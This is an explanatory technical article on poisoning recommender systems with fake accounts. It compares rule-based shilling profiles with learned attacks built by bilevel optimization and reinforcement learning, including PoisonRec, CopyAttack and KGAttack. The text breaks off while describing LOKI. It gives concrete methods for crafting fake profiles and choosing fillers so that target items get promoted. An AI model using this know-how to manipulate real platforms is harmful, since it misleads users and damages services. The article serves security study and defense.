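# Learned data-poisoning attacks on recommender systems, compared with heuristic shilling

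## How fake accounts can change what a recommender learns

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user from a large catalogue of films, products, songs or places. Most rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of everyone else. If people who buy a certain tent also tend to buy a certain stove, the system shows the stove to the next person who buys the tent, without needing any information about what tents and stoves are for.

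That dependence on other people's behaviour is also a weakness, because anyone who can open accounts can add to the data the system trains on. Data poisoning means corrupting a model by adding false records to its training data. The attacker usually wants the system to recommend a target item, such as their own product, to more people. They register fake accounts and give each one a fake profile, which is a list of clicks, purchases or ratings. Besides the target item, a profile contains filler items, which make the account similar to real users or simply help it look normal. The recommender trained on the poisoned data is called the victim model.

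Early researchers wrote the fake profiles using a fixed rule, such as "rate the target item highly and give average ratings to random other items". These are heuristic attacks, formerly called shilling. In a learned attack, a trained policy, a trained generator or a gradient-based optimization produces the profiles. What an attacker can learn depends on how the victim model turns records into recommendations.

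### From clicks to scores

Services record two kinds of feedback. Explicit feedback is a stated opinion, such as a rating of four stars out of five. Implicit feedback is behaviour that hints at a preference, such as a purchase, click or visit. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, built their attack for implicit feedback because real systems collect far more of it. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, explain that implicit feedback contains only positive observations. A missing purchase can mean that the user dislikes the item or that they might still buy it later.

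The simplest collaborative filter compares items directly and treats two as similar when many of the same users chose both. A standard measure, cosine similarity, divides the number of shared users by the square root of the product of the two items' user counts. An item's score for a user is the sum of its similarities to everything in that user's history. If a target item has 5 buyers and a filler item has 100, with none in common, their similarity is zero. If 60 fake accounts then buy both, the similarity becomes 60/√(65 × 160), or about 0.59. The target item's score rises by roughly that much for all 100 real buyers of the filler item, even though their own histories haven't changed.

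Most current systems use embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 64 to 256 of them, that represents one user or item. Matrix factorization, the basic model of this family, predicts the score of item $i$ for user $u$ by taking the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

$$\hat{x}_{ui} = w_u \cdot h_i$$

Here $w_u$ is the user's embedding and $h_i$ is the item's. Training starts with random values for both embeddings and adjusts them until the scores fit the recorded behaviour.

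"Fit" can mean several things. Weighted regularized matrix factorization (WRMF), a model that attackers often use, aims for a score of 1 where a user chose an item and 0 everywhere else, with extra weight on the ones. Rendle and colleagues objected that this trains the model to score at zero the very items it should later recommend. Their alternative, Bayesian Personalized Ranking or BPR, works with pairs. For every item $i$ that a user chose and every item $j$ that the user did not, the model should score $i$ above $j$:

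$$L_{\text{BPR}} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}) + \lambda \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so each term is the log of an estimated probability that the user prefers $i$ to $j$. The last term keeps the embeddings, written together as $\Theta$, from growing too large. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen item scores 2 points higher than the other item, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Changing the objective made a large difference in practice. On a sample of Netflix data, Rendle and colleagues found that a BPR model with 8 numbers per embedding ranked about as well as a WRMF model with 128.

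Graph models add a step before scoring. *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) treats every user and item as a node and every interaction as an edge. Each node starts with its own embedding. At each layer, the model replaces this with a weighted sum of the neighbours' embeddings, dividing each by $\sqrt{n_u}\sqrt{n_i}$, where $n_u$ is the user's number of interactions and $n_i$ the item's. A user's embedding then blends the embeddings of the items they chose, and an item's blends those of its users. LightGCN typically uses three layers, averages their outputs with the starting embeddings, scores by dot product and trains with the BPR loss. Two layers are enough to connect users who share an item. He and colleagues showed that the influence of user $v$ on user $u$ is then $\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u n_v}}\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}$, summed over the items they share. For two accounts with 38 interactions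 each that share one item, this is 1/380 if the item has 10 users and 1/38,000 if it has 1,000. A filler item with 1,000 users therefore connects a fake account to about a hundred times as many people as one with 10 users, but each connection is a hundredth as strong.

### Why a false click reaches real users

During training, the BPR procedure draws one triple of user, chosen item and unchosen item at a time and adjusts the three embeddings. Leaving out the term that keeps them small, the chosen item moves like this:

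$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj})\bigr)\,w_u$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the factor in brackets is near 1 when the model's prediction for the pair is badly wrong and near 0 when it is right. The update moves in the direction of the user's own embedding, and the same rule applies to real and fake users.

Suppose a fake account has the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and clicks a target item at (−0.1, 0.5). With an overall step of 0.5, the item moves to (0.35, 0.55). For a real user at (1.0, 0.2), whose tastes resemble the fake account's, the item's score rises from 0 to 0.46. For another real user at (−0.8, 0.3), whose tastes are nearly opposite, it falls from 0.23 to about −0.12. In general, a real user's score for the item changes by the step times the dot product of the real and fake users' embeddings, so a fake account promotes the item to people it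 resembles and can demote it for others.

A fake account's filler items determine which real users it resembles. The training step that moves an item towards its users also moves each user towards the items they chose and away from those they did not. If an attacker fills a profile with films that a certain group of viewers loves, training places the fake account near that group, and the account's click on the target item then pulls that item towards the group too. A heuristic attack selects fillers by rule, while a learned attack optimises the selection to raise the target item in as many users' recommendation lists as possible.

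Real users pull on the item too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, derived the point at which the pulls balance for a factorization model that predicts ratings. With $r$ for a rating, item $j$'s final embedding satisfies

$$\lambda h_j = \sum_{\text{real } u} (r_{uj} - w_u \cdot h_j)\, w_u \;+\; \sum_{\text{fake } f} (r_{fj} - w_f \cdot h_j)\, w_f$$

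where both sums run over the users who rated the item. Each of them contributes their own embedding, weighted by the error that remains in the model's prediction of their rating. From this condition Li and colleagues also obtained the effect of changing a single fake rating, and that effect shrinks as the item collects more raters. An obscure item moves easily and a bestseller hardly at all. The calculation is approximate, because it holds the real users' embeddings fixed when in fact they shift as well.

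### The attacker's problem in two levels

An attacker who wants the best possible fake profiles faces one optimization nested inside another:

$$\min_{\hat{X}} \; L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{rec}}(\theta;\, X, \hat{X})$$

Let $X$ be the real interactions and $\hat{X}$ the fake ones, stored as a table of zeros and ones with a row for each fake account and a column for each item. At the inner level, the recommender trains on both and ends up with parameters $\theta^*$. At the outer level, the attacker chooses $\hat{X}$ so that the trained model serves their goal. To promote a target item, Tang and colleagues convert each real user's scores into shares that add up to 1, take the negative logarithm of the target item's share, and sum over real users only, because recommendations to the fake accounts don't matter. In 2020, they could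 find no earlier work that explicitly stated the problem in this form. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, a 2024 survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues, uses it as the general definition of a poisoning attack.

The same formulation can represent other goals by changing the outer loss. An attacker may want to push a rival's item down, called a nuke attack, or to ruin the recommendations altogether. Li and colleagues also describe a mixed goal in which the attacker promotes an item while disturbing all other predictions as little as possible, to make the attack less noticeable.

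Solving the problem exactly is impractical, partly because an account either clicked an item or did not, while gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly. Attackers therefore let the entries of the table take fractional values, follow the gradient, and then convert the entries back to zeros and ones. In a small synthetic test, Tang and colleagues turned every entry of at least 0.2 into a click. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed number of top-scoring items for each fake account. Either conversion can undo part of the optimization's gain.

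Checking every table is infeasible because $F$ fake accounts and $I$ items allow $2^{F \times I}$ of them. For 60 accounts and a catalogue of 3,232 films, that number has more than 58,000 digits. Even with a limit of 38 items per account, the bound that Xie and colleagues give has about 8,000 digits.

To evaluate a candidate table of fake data properly, the attacker has to train a recommender on it. Tang and colleagues' synthetic test had only 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, yet one attack took 50 rounds of changes to the fake data with 100 training steps in each, or 5,000 steps in total. Computing an exact gradient also requires storing the model's state at every training step, so memory and computing time both grow with the length of training. The attack worked in that test, putting the target item in more and more top-10 lists as the rounds went on. The model's accuracy for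 real users barely changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have noticed little. However, the test gave the attacker a very generous allowance of one fake user for every nine real ones.

### What one percent buys

The attack budget limits the number of fake accounts and the number of interactions each may have. Researchers usually state the number of accounts as a percentage of real users, commonly 1%.

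Xie and colleagues, for example, use MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings from a research group at the University of Minnesota. They turn it into implicit feedback by keeping only the five-star ratings, which leaves 6,014 users, 3,232 films and 226,310 interactions, an average of 38 per user. A budget of 1% of users, with profiles of average length, allows about 60 fake accounts with 38 interactions each. Together they add roughly 2,280 false records, which is also about 1% of the total.

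This small addition can still matter because the fake records are not spread evenly over the catalogue. The average film in this data has 70 five-star ratings. If all 60 fake accounts include an average film as their target, they nearly double its count. Many films fall below the average, and the count more than doubles for any with fewer than 60. Xie and colleagues promote five target items at once. If every profile contained all five, 300 of the 2,280 records would go to target items and the other 1,980 would be fillers. A learned attack could improve on a rule by choosing these fillers better.

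Percentages also make it hard to see how much work an attack takes. In the same study, 1% means 131 accounts on Gowalla, a dataset of place check-ins, and 526 accounts on Amazon-book, where profiles of average length add up to about 30,000 false records. On a service with 100 million users, 1% would mean a million accounts. Results at 1% on a small public dataset are therefore more useful for judging how sensitive a model is than for estimating how much work it would take to attack a large platform.

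### What the attacker knows and can touch

Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the recommender's data, algorithm and parameters. They cited Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that one should judge a system's security as if the adversary knew its design. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls such an attacker white-box and treats the setting as a worst-case benchmark, since outsiders rarely get such access.

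An attacker who cannot see the victim model cannot run the inner level of the problem on it. Instead, the attacker usually trains a surrogate model, a local recommender that stands in for the victim, then solves the two-level problem against it and injects the resulting profiles into the real system. The attack succeeds only if it transfers, meaning that profiles built on one model also work on another. Tang and colleagues found that earlier experiments had used the same model as both surrogate and victim, which amounts to white-box testing and can make an attack look stronger than it would be in use. Xie and colleagues call it "wishful" to assume that poison made for one model will work on others.

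The attacker still needs data to train the surrogate. Tang and colleagues argued that much of this data is public, such as product reviews on Amazon, follower lists on Twitter and upvotes on Quora. The argument is weaker for purchases and viewing histories, which few services publish.

Papers label these in-between cases inconsistently. Xie and colleagues use "grey-box" for a setting where the attacker has all the real interactions but no knowledge of the victim model. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker with some share of the training data and no knowledge of the model. Tang and colleagues also use "black-box" for tests on unfamiliar victim models, although their attacker has the dataset. Two "black-box" results may therefore involve attackers with quite different resources, so it is safer to check what each attacker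 knows about the data and the model.

All of these attackers act before or during training. To change recommendations afterwards without retraining, they would have to break into real users' accounts and alter their histories, which Tang and colleagues set aside as an ordinary security problem. Attackers can also target recommenders that train jointly on users' own devices, which send parameter updates to a central server instead of raw data. An attacker who controls some of those devices can send false updates, which is called model poisoning. Wang and colleagues note that this is mostly infeasible against a recommender that trains centrally, where users supply only data.

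### Measuring success with HR@K and NDCG@K

In ordinary recommender research, a hit is a recommended item that the user actually chose. Attack researchers instead count a hit when a target item appears in a real user's top-$K$ list, so a higher hit ratio (HR@K) is better for the attacker. The exact definition of HR@K varies between papers. Suppose there are two target items and four real users. One user's top-10 list contains both targets, another's contains one, and the other two contain neither. Xie and colleagues count a user as a hit if at least one target item appears, so HR@10 is 2/4, or 0.5. Wang and colleagues also average over target items, so HR@10 is 3/8, or 0.375, because the targets fill three of eight possible places.

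HR@K doesn't depend on an item's position within the list. NDCG@K (normalized discounted cumulative gain) gives a target item at position $m$ a credit of $1/\log_2(m+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.33 for seventh. It then divides each user's total by the best total possible and averages over users. If there are four users and a single target item is first in one user's list, seventh in another's and missing from the other two, NDCG@10 is (1 + 0.33)/4, or about 0.33. If an attack lifts the item from seventh to third for the second user, NDCG@10 rises to 0.375, while HR@10 stays at 0.5.

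Both numbers are hard to interpret without the same model's figure on clean data. Xie and colleagues drew five target items at random from MovieLens-1M and injected no fake accounts. At least one of the five still appeared in the top 20 for 6.1% of users under WRMF, 4.2% under LightGCN, and 1.5% under SimGCL, a later graph model.

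## Heuristic shilling: fake profiles written by rule

Shilling attacks are named after the shill, someone a seller plants in a crowd to praise the goods. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) published the first attacks on collaborative filtering in *Promoting Recommendations*. In a follow-up two years later, they copied the complete profiles of real users and added a high rating for the target item. The copies blended in well, but making them required access to the ratings database. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested two rules that an outsider could follow using a few public statistics, and these became the standard baselines. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew very little about the ratings.

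All of this work concerned systems that predict star ratings from nearest neighbours. A user-based system looks for people whose past ratings resemble Ana's and averages their opinions of the film in question. Lam and Riedl used this version:

$$p_{ui} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v s_{uv}\,(r_{vi} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |s_{uv}|}$$

Here $p_{ui}$ is the predicted rating, $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating, $s_{uv}$ is the similarity between users $u$ and $v$, and the sums run over the 20 most similar users who have rated item $i$. An item-based system instead finds films with a similar pattern of ratings to the film in question and averages Ana's ratings of them.

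### Five rules

*Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, 2006) describes the main rules. The first four in the table below promote the target item by giving it the highest rating. The love/hate attack demotes the target by giving it the lowest rating, but swapping the high and low ratings turns it into a promotion attack.

| Attack | Fillers picked on purpose | Ratings for the remaining, random fillers | What the attacker must know |
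|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Scattered around the average of all ratings | One site-wide average |
| Average | None | Scattered around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, rated highest | Same as random | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Favourites of a chosen audience, rated highest | Lowest possible | A few of that audience's favourites |
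| Love/hate | None | Highest possible | Nothing |

The random attack works mainly because neighbours must have rated the target item. A film with eight ratings can supply at most eight genuine neighbours, so 25 fake accounts can fill most of a neighbourhood of 20, even if they resemble Ana only slightly.

The average attack makes fake profiles more like real users' profiles by building them from items' average ratings. An item's average is a good guess at how any given user would rate it, so such a profile agrees mildly with many users. These averages are often easy to get. Lam and Riedl pointed out that MovieLens showed them to its users and that the Internet Movie Database published them for films.

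A bandwagon attacker needs even less information, because the fake profiles include bestsellers, which anyone can identify. A few bestsellers collect a large share of all ratings, so a profile that includes them overlaps with almost every other user's. Williams reports that this attack is nearly as effective as the average attack against user-based systems.

Love/hate exploits the subtraction in the formula above. A profile with 38 fillers at five stars and the target at one star has an average rating of 4.9, so its rating of the target counts as −3.9. If the fillers averaged 3.6, the same one-star rating would count as only −2.5. Williams found love/hate to be among the most effective ways to demote an item in a user-based system.

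### A worked example

Suppose five people have rated some of seven films, and an attacker wants to promote the seventh to Ana. Two of the films are hits that most people have seen. The attacker can add three accounts with four ratings each, following either the random or the bandwagon rule.

| Profile | Hit 1 | Hit 2 | C | D | E | F | Target | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
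| Ana | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | – | 1 | – | – | 2 | 0.90 |
| Cara | 4 | 5 | – | – | 2 | – | 1 | 0.40 |
| Dan | 1 | – | 3 | 4 | – | – | 4 | −0.77 |
| Ella | 4 | 3 | – | – | – | 2 | – | 0.45 |
| Random 1 | – | – | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Random 2 | – | – | 4 | – | 2 | 3 | 5 | −0.13 |
| Random 3 | 3 | – | 2 | – | – | 4 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Bandwagon 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | – | – | – | 5 | 0.55 |
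| Bandwagon 2 | 5 | 5 | – | – | 4 | – | 5 | 0.53 |
| Bandwagon 3 | 5 | 5 | – | – | – | 2 | 5 | 0.53 |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example subtracts the middle of the scale, 3, from every rating, rather than each user's own average. Ana's ratings become +2, +1, −1 and −2, and Ben's become +2, +1, −2 and −1. Their similarity is the sum of the products over the films they share, 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, divided by the product of the two profiles' lengths, √10 × √10 = 10, which gives 0.9. The predicted rating is the average of the target's ratings, weighted by each rater's similarity to the user and leaving out raters whose similarity is negative.

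Before the attack, only Ben and Cara count, and the prediction is (0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 1)/1.3, or 1.7 stars. Both attacks use twelve ratings. The random profiles raise the prediction only to 2.5, because one of them happens to disagree with Ana and drops out, and the other two have little weight. The bandwagon profiles raise it to 3.5, because all three give high ratings to the two films Ana likes best.

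The attacks also change the similarity between items. When the same calculation is applied to columns instead of rows, the similarity between Hit 1 and the target starts at −0.65, since the people who liked one disliked the other. The random attack raises it to −0.38 and the bandwagon attack to +0.28. After the bandwagon attack, an item-based system would treat the target as something for fans of Hit 1. However, three fake accounts are a large addition to a table of five users, and the effect is much weaker when the hit has thousands of genuine ratings.

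### User-based and item-based systems under attack

Lam and Riedl ran the random and average attacks on 999,799 MovieLens ratings from 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films, from an unreleased title with no ratings to one with 2,654, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts. Against the user-based system, 100 accounts raised the predicted ratings of the targets by 0.83 stars with the random rule and 1.30 with the average rule. Against the item-based system, the increases were only 0.07 and 0.47 stars, respectively.

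The gap was even clearer in recommendation lists. Before the attack, a user's top 40 in the user-based system contained 0.57 target films on average. The average rule raised that by 1,918%, to about 11.5, so target films filled more than a quarter of the list. In the item-based system, the average rule raised the number from 0.24 to about 0.5. The random rule raised it more, to about 0.8, even though it had barely moved the predicted ratings. Lam and Riedl concluded that researchers should judge an attack by its effect on recommendation lists, which is what HR@K now measures. They could not explain why random profiles meant to demote films in the item-based system made those films appear more than three times as often.

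The ranking of the two systems is probably more reliable than the size of the effects, because Lam and Riedl had each fake account rate every film in the catalogue to maximise its overlap with real users. One hundred accounts were only 1.3% of the user base, but they added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the real users had given. The usual modern budget adds about 1% as many. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings.

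It makes sense that the item-based system holds up better. It predicts by averaging Ana's own ratings, which the attacker cannot change, so the attacker can only change which of her films count as similar to the target. A bestseller's many genuine buyers make it a useful filler against a user-based system, but here they dilute the effect of the fake accounts. If the filler item in the earlier cosine example had 2,000 buyers instead of 100, the same 60 fake accounts would produce a similarity of only 0.16 instead of 0.59.

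Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based systems, but an attack designed for those systems soon followed. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) introduced the segment attack. It developed from an attack on a single user, in which each fake profile gives top ratings to that user's favourites and to the target item. This worked but was impractical, because the attacker had to know the user's tastes in detail and create new profiles for every victim. The segment attack is aimed instead at a group with shared tastes, which is easier to find. Each fake profile gives top ratings to the target and a handful of films the group loves, and one star to everything else, so that the target's ratings resemble those of these films and few others.

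Mobasher and colleagues tested this on a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users. They targeted users who had given at least four stars to any three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. With fake accounts equal to 1% of users, the attack put the target film in this group's lists far more often than an average attack did, and had a smaller effect on everyone else. It remained strong when they included people who liked any two of the five films. So the item-based system was robust mainly against attacks that weren't designed to exploit how it worked.

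The segment attack also suits a seller better, since horror fans are the likely buyers of a horror film, and recommending it to gardeners invites complaints. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues had earlier considered a version that would also demote competing titles in the same genre. They noted that in a user-based system, a profile that gives low ratings to a genre's other books would no longer resemble the people who enjoy that genre, so the system would not use it as their neighbour.

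### Fake visits divided by linear programming

Some recommenders need no ratings. A co-visitation system counts how often people view two items in the same session, and shows the items with the strongest links under headings such as "related videos". Yang, Gong and Cai promoted a target by adding fake visits that pair it with other items, called anchors, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017). In one of their small examples, ten fake co-visits with each of two anchors put the target in both anchors' lists.

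With a limited number of fake visits, the attacker has to decide which anchors to use and how many visits to spend on each. A simplified version of the problem is

$$\max_{a} \sum_j a_j\, p_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j\, c_j \le m, \qquad a_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of visitors who see anchor $j$, $c_j$ is the number of fake co-visits needed to enter its list, $m$ is the budget, and $a_j$ is 1 if the attacker uses that anchor. Suppose the budget is 20. One anchor reaches 10% of visitors and costs 20, while two others reach 6% and 5% and cost 10 each. The two smaller anchors are the better purchase, because together they reach 11% if their audiences don't overlap.

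This attack falls between the heuristic and learned kinds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, classify it as optimization, and it does maximise a stated goal. But the targeted system only counts visits, so the attacker can calculate the effect of each fake visit directly, without solving an inner training problem. The calculation depends on knowing the counts. Yang and colleagues considered attackers who know the whole table of co-visits, who know only the items' popularity and recommendation lists, or who know only the lists. The less informed attackers estimate the missing data. As a defence, Yang and colleagues suggested that sites round the view counts they display, showing "2000+" instead of 3,827, for example, and count only visits from registered users.

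### When there are no ratings to set

Most of the learned attacks in later sections target implicit feedback, which removes several of the distinctions between heuristic attacks. Williams notes that the random and average attacks differ only in how they rate their fillers, so without ratings they are the same attack. The love/hate attack loses its meaning, because a click cannot express dislike. A segment attacker can still click on an audience's favourites but cannot mark the other items down. A random attack differs from a bandwagon attack only in drawing its fillers from all items rather than from popular ones.

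The choice of fillers still matters a great deal. In the MovieLens-1M data described earlier, a fake profile with five target items and 33 random fillers shares about 0.4 fillers with the average real user, and none with many users. If each filler had 1,000 users instead of the average 70, the overlap would be about 5.5. For models built on embeddings or graphs, more overlap does not always mean more influence. LightGCN, for example, gives less weight to each connection through a popular item.

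Burke and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker has to work differently when a site learns from implicit feedback such as browsing. A fake account must visit pages instead of assigning them scores, and its visits may leave traces in the server logs.

### The case for and against rules

Cheng and colleagues criticise heuristic attacks for lacking precision and for generating profiles in only one way, which makes them easier to detect. The average attack, for example, chooses fillers without regard to whether they help the target, so it would use the same kind for a horror film as for a children's cartoon. In a bandwagon or segment attack, every account contains the same hand-picked items as well as the same target, an overlap that is rare among real users. Wang and colleagues describe the move towards adaptive attacks as a response to this problem, since a defender who has worked out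 a fixed rule can look for it.

Williams was more optimistic about what defenders could gain from this. Researchers had designed the rules by working backwards from the recommendation algorithms, so he expected profiles that broke the rules to be less effective. If a detector caught the known patterns, attackers would have to use weaker profiles and more of them, and large attacks are easier to notice. His argument is reasonable for nearest-neighbour systems, but it depends on the rules being close to the best an attacker can do, and nobody designed them with embeddings or graph models in mind. A learned attack that was both stronger and less regular would weaken the argument.

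A laptop can write 60 random profiles by rule in a fraction of a second, whereas even a toy version of the two-level problem took thousands of training steps. Rules also require no surrogate model or feedback from the victim. A bandwagon profile is the same whatever model the victim uses, so the attacker cannot fail by training against the wrong one.

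## PoisonRec and other attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can also work by trial and error, injecting some fake profiles, checking whether the target item appears in more recommendation lists, and changing the next profiles accordingly. Reinforcement learning automates this process. A program called an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

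Song, Li and colleagues (2020) applied reinforcement learning to fake accounts in *PoisonRec*. The state is the list of items a fake account has clicked so far, and the action is the next item to click. The policy adds one item at a time until the account reaches its limit. The resulting sequence, called a trajectory, becomes the fake profile. The agent injects a batch of these profiles into the victim recommender's data, and its reward is how often the recommender then shows the target items to users. The agent can learn from this reward without access to the recommender's parameters or gradients.

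The simplest way to improve a policy is called a policy gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of click $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\theta$ are the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ is the step size. The profile's reward is $R$, and $b$ is the average reward of recent profiles. The update makes every click in a profile more likely if the profile's reward is above this average, and less likely if it is below.

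Suppose the policy is equally likely to finish a profile with filler A or filler B. The profile with A puts the target item into 12 of 50 lists, and the profile with B puts it into 4, so the average is 8. With a step size of 0.05 and one adjustable score per filler, these two results raise the probability of choosing A from 50% to 60%.

The agent receives a single reward at the end, so training also makes the useless clicks in a successful profile more likely. The agent has to try many profiles to separate the useful clicks from the rest.

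### Twelve small choices instead of one large one

The MovieLens-1M data described earlier has 3,232 films. A policy that chooses among them directly has to score every film at every click, and it learns little about a film until it has tried that film. PoisonRec uses a Biased Complete Binary Tree instead. Each item sits at the end of a branch, and the policy reaches it through a series of left-or-right decisions. Twelve decisions are enough for this catalogue, since they can distinguish 4,096 items.

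The probability of choosing an item is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the policy is equally likely to take either branch at all twelve branchings, the item's probability is 1 in 4,096. If the policy learns to take the correct branch 90% of the time at each one, the probability rises to 28%. A decision near the top of the tree also affects hundreds of items, which speeds up learning if items on the same branch have similar effects on the victim and slows it down if they don't.

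A designer can also bias the tree to make some items easier to reach. With five target items among 3,232, a policy that chose all items with equal probability would click a target about once in 646 clicks. If the first decision separated the targets from all other items, an untrained policy would click a target half the time.

Song and colleagues tested PoisonRec on eight widely used recommendation algorithms and four datasets, and reported good results on various systems. In another group's MovieLens test, PoisonRec put the target item in the top 20 for 61% of users, compared with 46% for profiles that combined the target with random fillers (Chen, Fan and colleagues, *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations*, 2022).

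### Copying real people's profiles

PoisonRec generates each profile from scratch. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes CopyAttack, which instead copies the histories of real users from another site, on the theory that real behaviour is harder to detect. In the first experiment, the target system recommended films from MovieLens-10M, and the agent copied user histories from Flixster, a film site with 5,815 of the same films.

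The agent makes two decisions for each fake account. First, it picks one of 93,702 Flixster users. Fan and colleagues grouped these users by taste into a three-level tree, with a small policy network at each branching point. With 46 branches at each level, the tree has room for 46³, or 97,336, users. For a second experiment, with 478,471 Netflix users, they used six levels, which need nine branches each. Without the tree, training on the Netflix data did not finish within 48 hours, while the full attack took only a few hours. In both experiments, the agent could pick only users whose history included the target item.

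Second, the agent decides how much of the history to keep, from 10% to 100%. It keeps a window around the target item, so the remaining films are those the person chose at around the same time as the target.

The attacker sets up 50 accounts in the victim system before the attack and checks their recommendations after every three injections. The reward is the share of these accounts whose top $K$ recommendations include the target item.

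In the MovieLens-10M experiment, 30 copied profiles raised HR@20 from 3.8% to 26.0%. Most of this gain came from requiring the profiles to contain the target item. Randomly chosen profiles that met this requirement, trimmed to 70% of their length, gave 17.7%. Without the requirement or the trimming, the trained agent did not raise HR@20. With the requirement but no trimming, it reached 8.6%, below the 11.7% from copying complete histories at random.

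Fan and colleagues ranked the target against 100 randomly chosen films instead of the full catalogue of 6,984. A randomly placed film would reach the top 20 of such a list about 20% of the time. The attack therefore moved the target from well below an average film to slightly above one. In a full ranking, the target would still be thousands of places from the top.

The copied profiles were also unusually long, averaging 695 films, while a real user in this MovieLens data has 23 interactions. The 30 accounts made up less than 0.2% of the dataset's users but added about 20,900 records, or nearly 5% of the dataset. Flixster users picked without regard to the target contributed only 46 films each. The copied profiles were probably longer because the target films had fewer than ten interactions on MovieLens, and people who have seen an obscure film have often seen hundreds of others. An operator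 could find these accounts by their length alone, even though each copies a real person.

### Using public facts about the items

Chen and colleagues' KGAttack uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links such as "James Cameron directed *Avatar*", to narrow the choice of fillers. To promote the fifth *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, the agent can find the first one through their shared actors, producers and genre. People who liked the first film are good candidates for the fifth, and the attacker needs no viewing data to work this out.

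Each profile starts with the target item. To add another item, the agent chooses an anchor from the items already in the profile, then picks from a pool of items within two links of the anchor. The pool holds 200 films for MovieLens-1M and 50 items for the other two datasets, which cover books and musicians. At some steps, the procedure makes the target the anchor so that the profile doesn't drift too far from it.

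Chen and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\psi,\, 1+\psi)\,A\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The ratio $\rho$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one. The advantage $A$ is how much better the result was than a second network, called the critic, had predicted. If $\psi$ is 0.2 and the policy chose a successful item with a probability of 10%, the objective rewards raising that probability to 12% but no further until the agent has collected new results. This keeps a few lucky profiles from changing the whole policy, which is useful when each result is hard to obtain.

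The attack could use up to 75 fake accounts and checked 50 spy accounts after every three injections. On MovieLens-1M, it put the target item in the top 20 for 67% of users, six points more than PoisonRec. Random fillers reached 46%, so learning from feedback made a larger difference than the knowledge graph. On the other two datasets, the attack's lead over PoisonRec was one point or less. Like Fan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues ranked the target among only 100 candidates, which inflates all of these percentages.

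The six-point lead is also small compared with the effect of minor settings. When Chen and colleagues let the pool include films up to three links from the anchor instead of two, HR@20 fell from 67% to 51%, but with four links it was 61%. There is no obvious reason why three links should be worse than both two and four. The test used ten target items, so part of the variation is probably chance.

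In these tests, as in CopyAttack's, the victim was PinSage, a graph model that computes embeddings from a node's neighbours. It can include new accounts without retraining, and both groups kept its parameters fixed. Chen and colleagues call this an evasion attack because the fake profiles change the model's input but not its training. They also attacked two models that were retrained on the poisoned data: NeuMF, which combines matrix factorization with a neural network, and KGCN, which itself uses a knowledge graph. KGAttack beat almost all the alternatives against both. Its knowledge graph helped most against KGCN, presumably because KGCN relies on the same links between items.

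### Practising on a simulator

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* that an attacker cannot realistically train an agent on a live service. Retraining a large recommender takes a few hours to days. The attacker cannot trigger retraining or find out when it happens, and platforms limit how often an account can interact with them. Their attack, LOKI, therefore trains its agent on a local simulator made of several recommenders. The simulator ranks items by a weighted average of their positions in each model's list.

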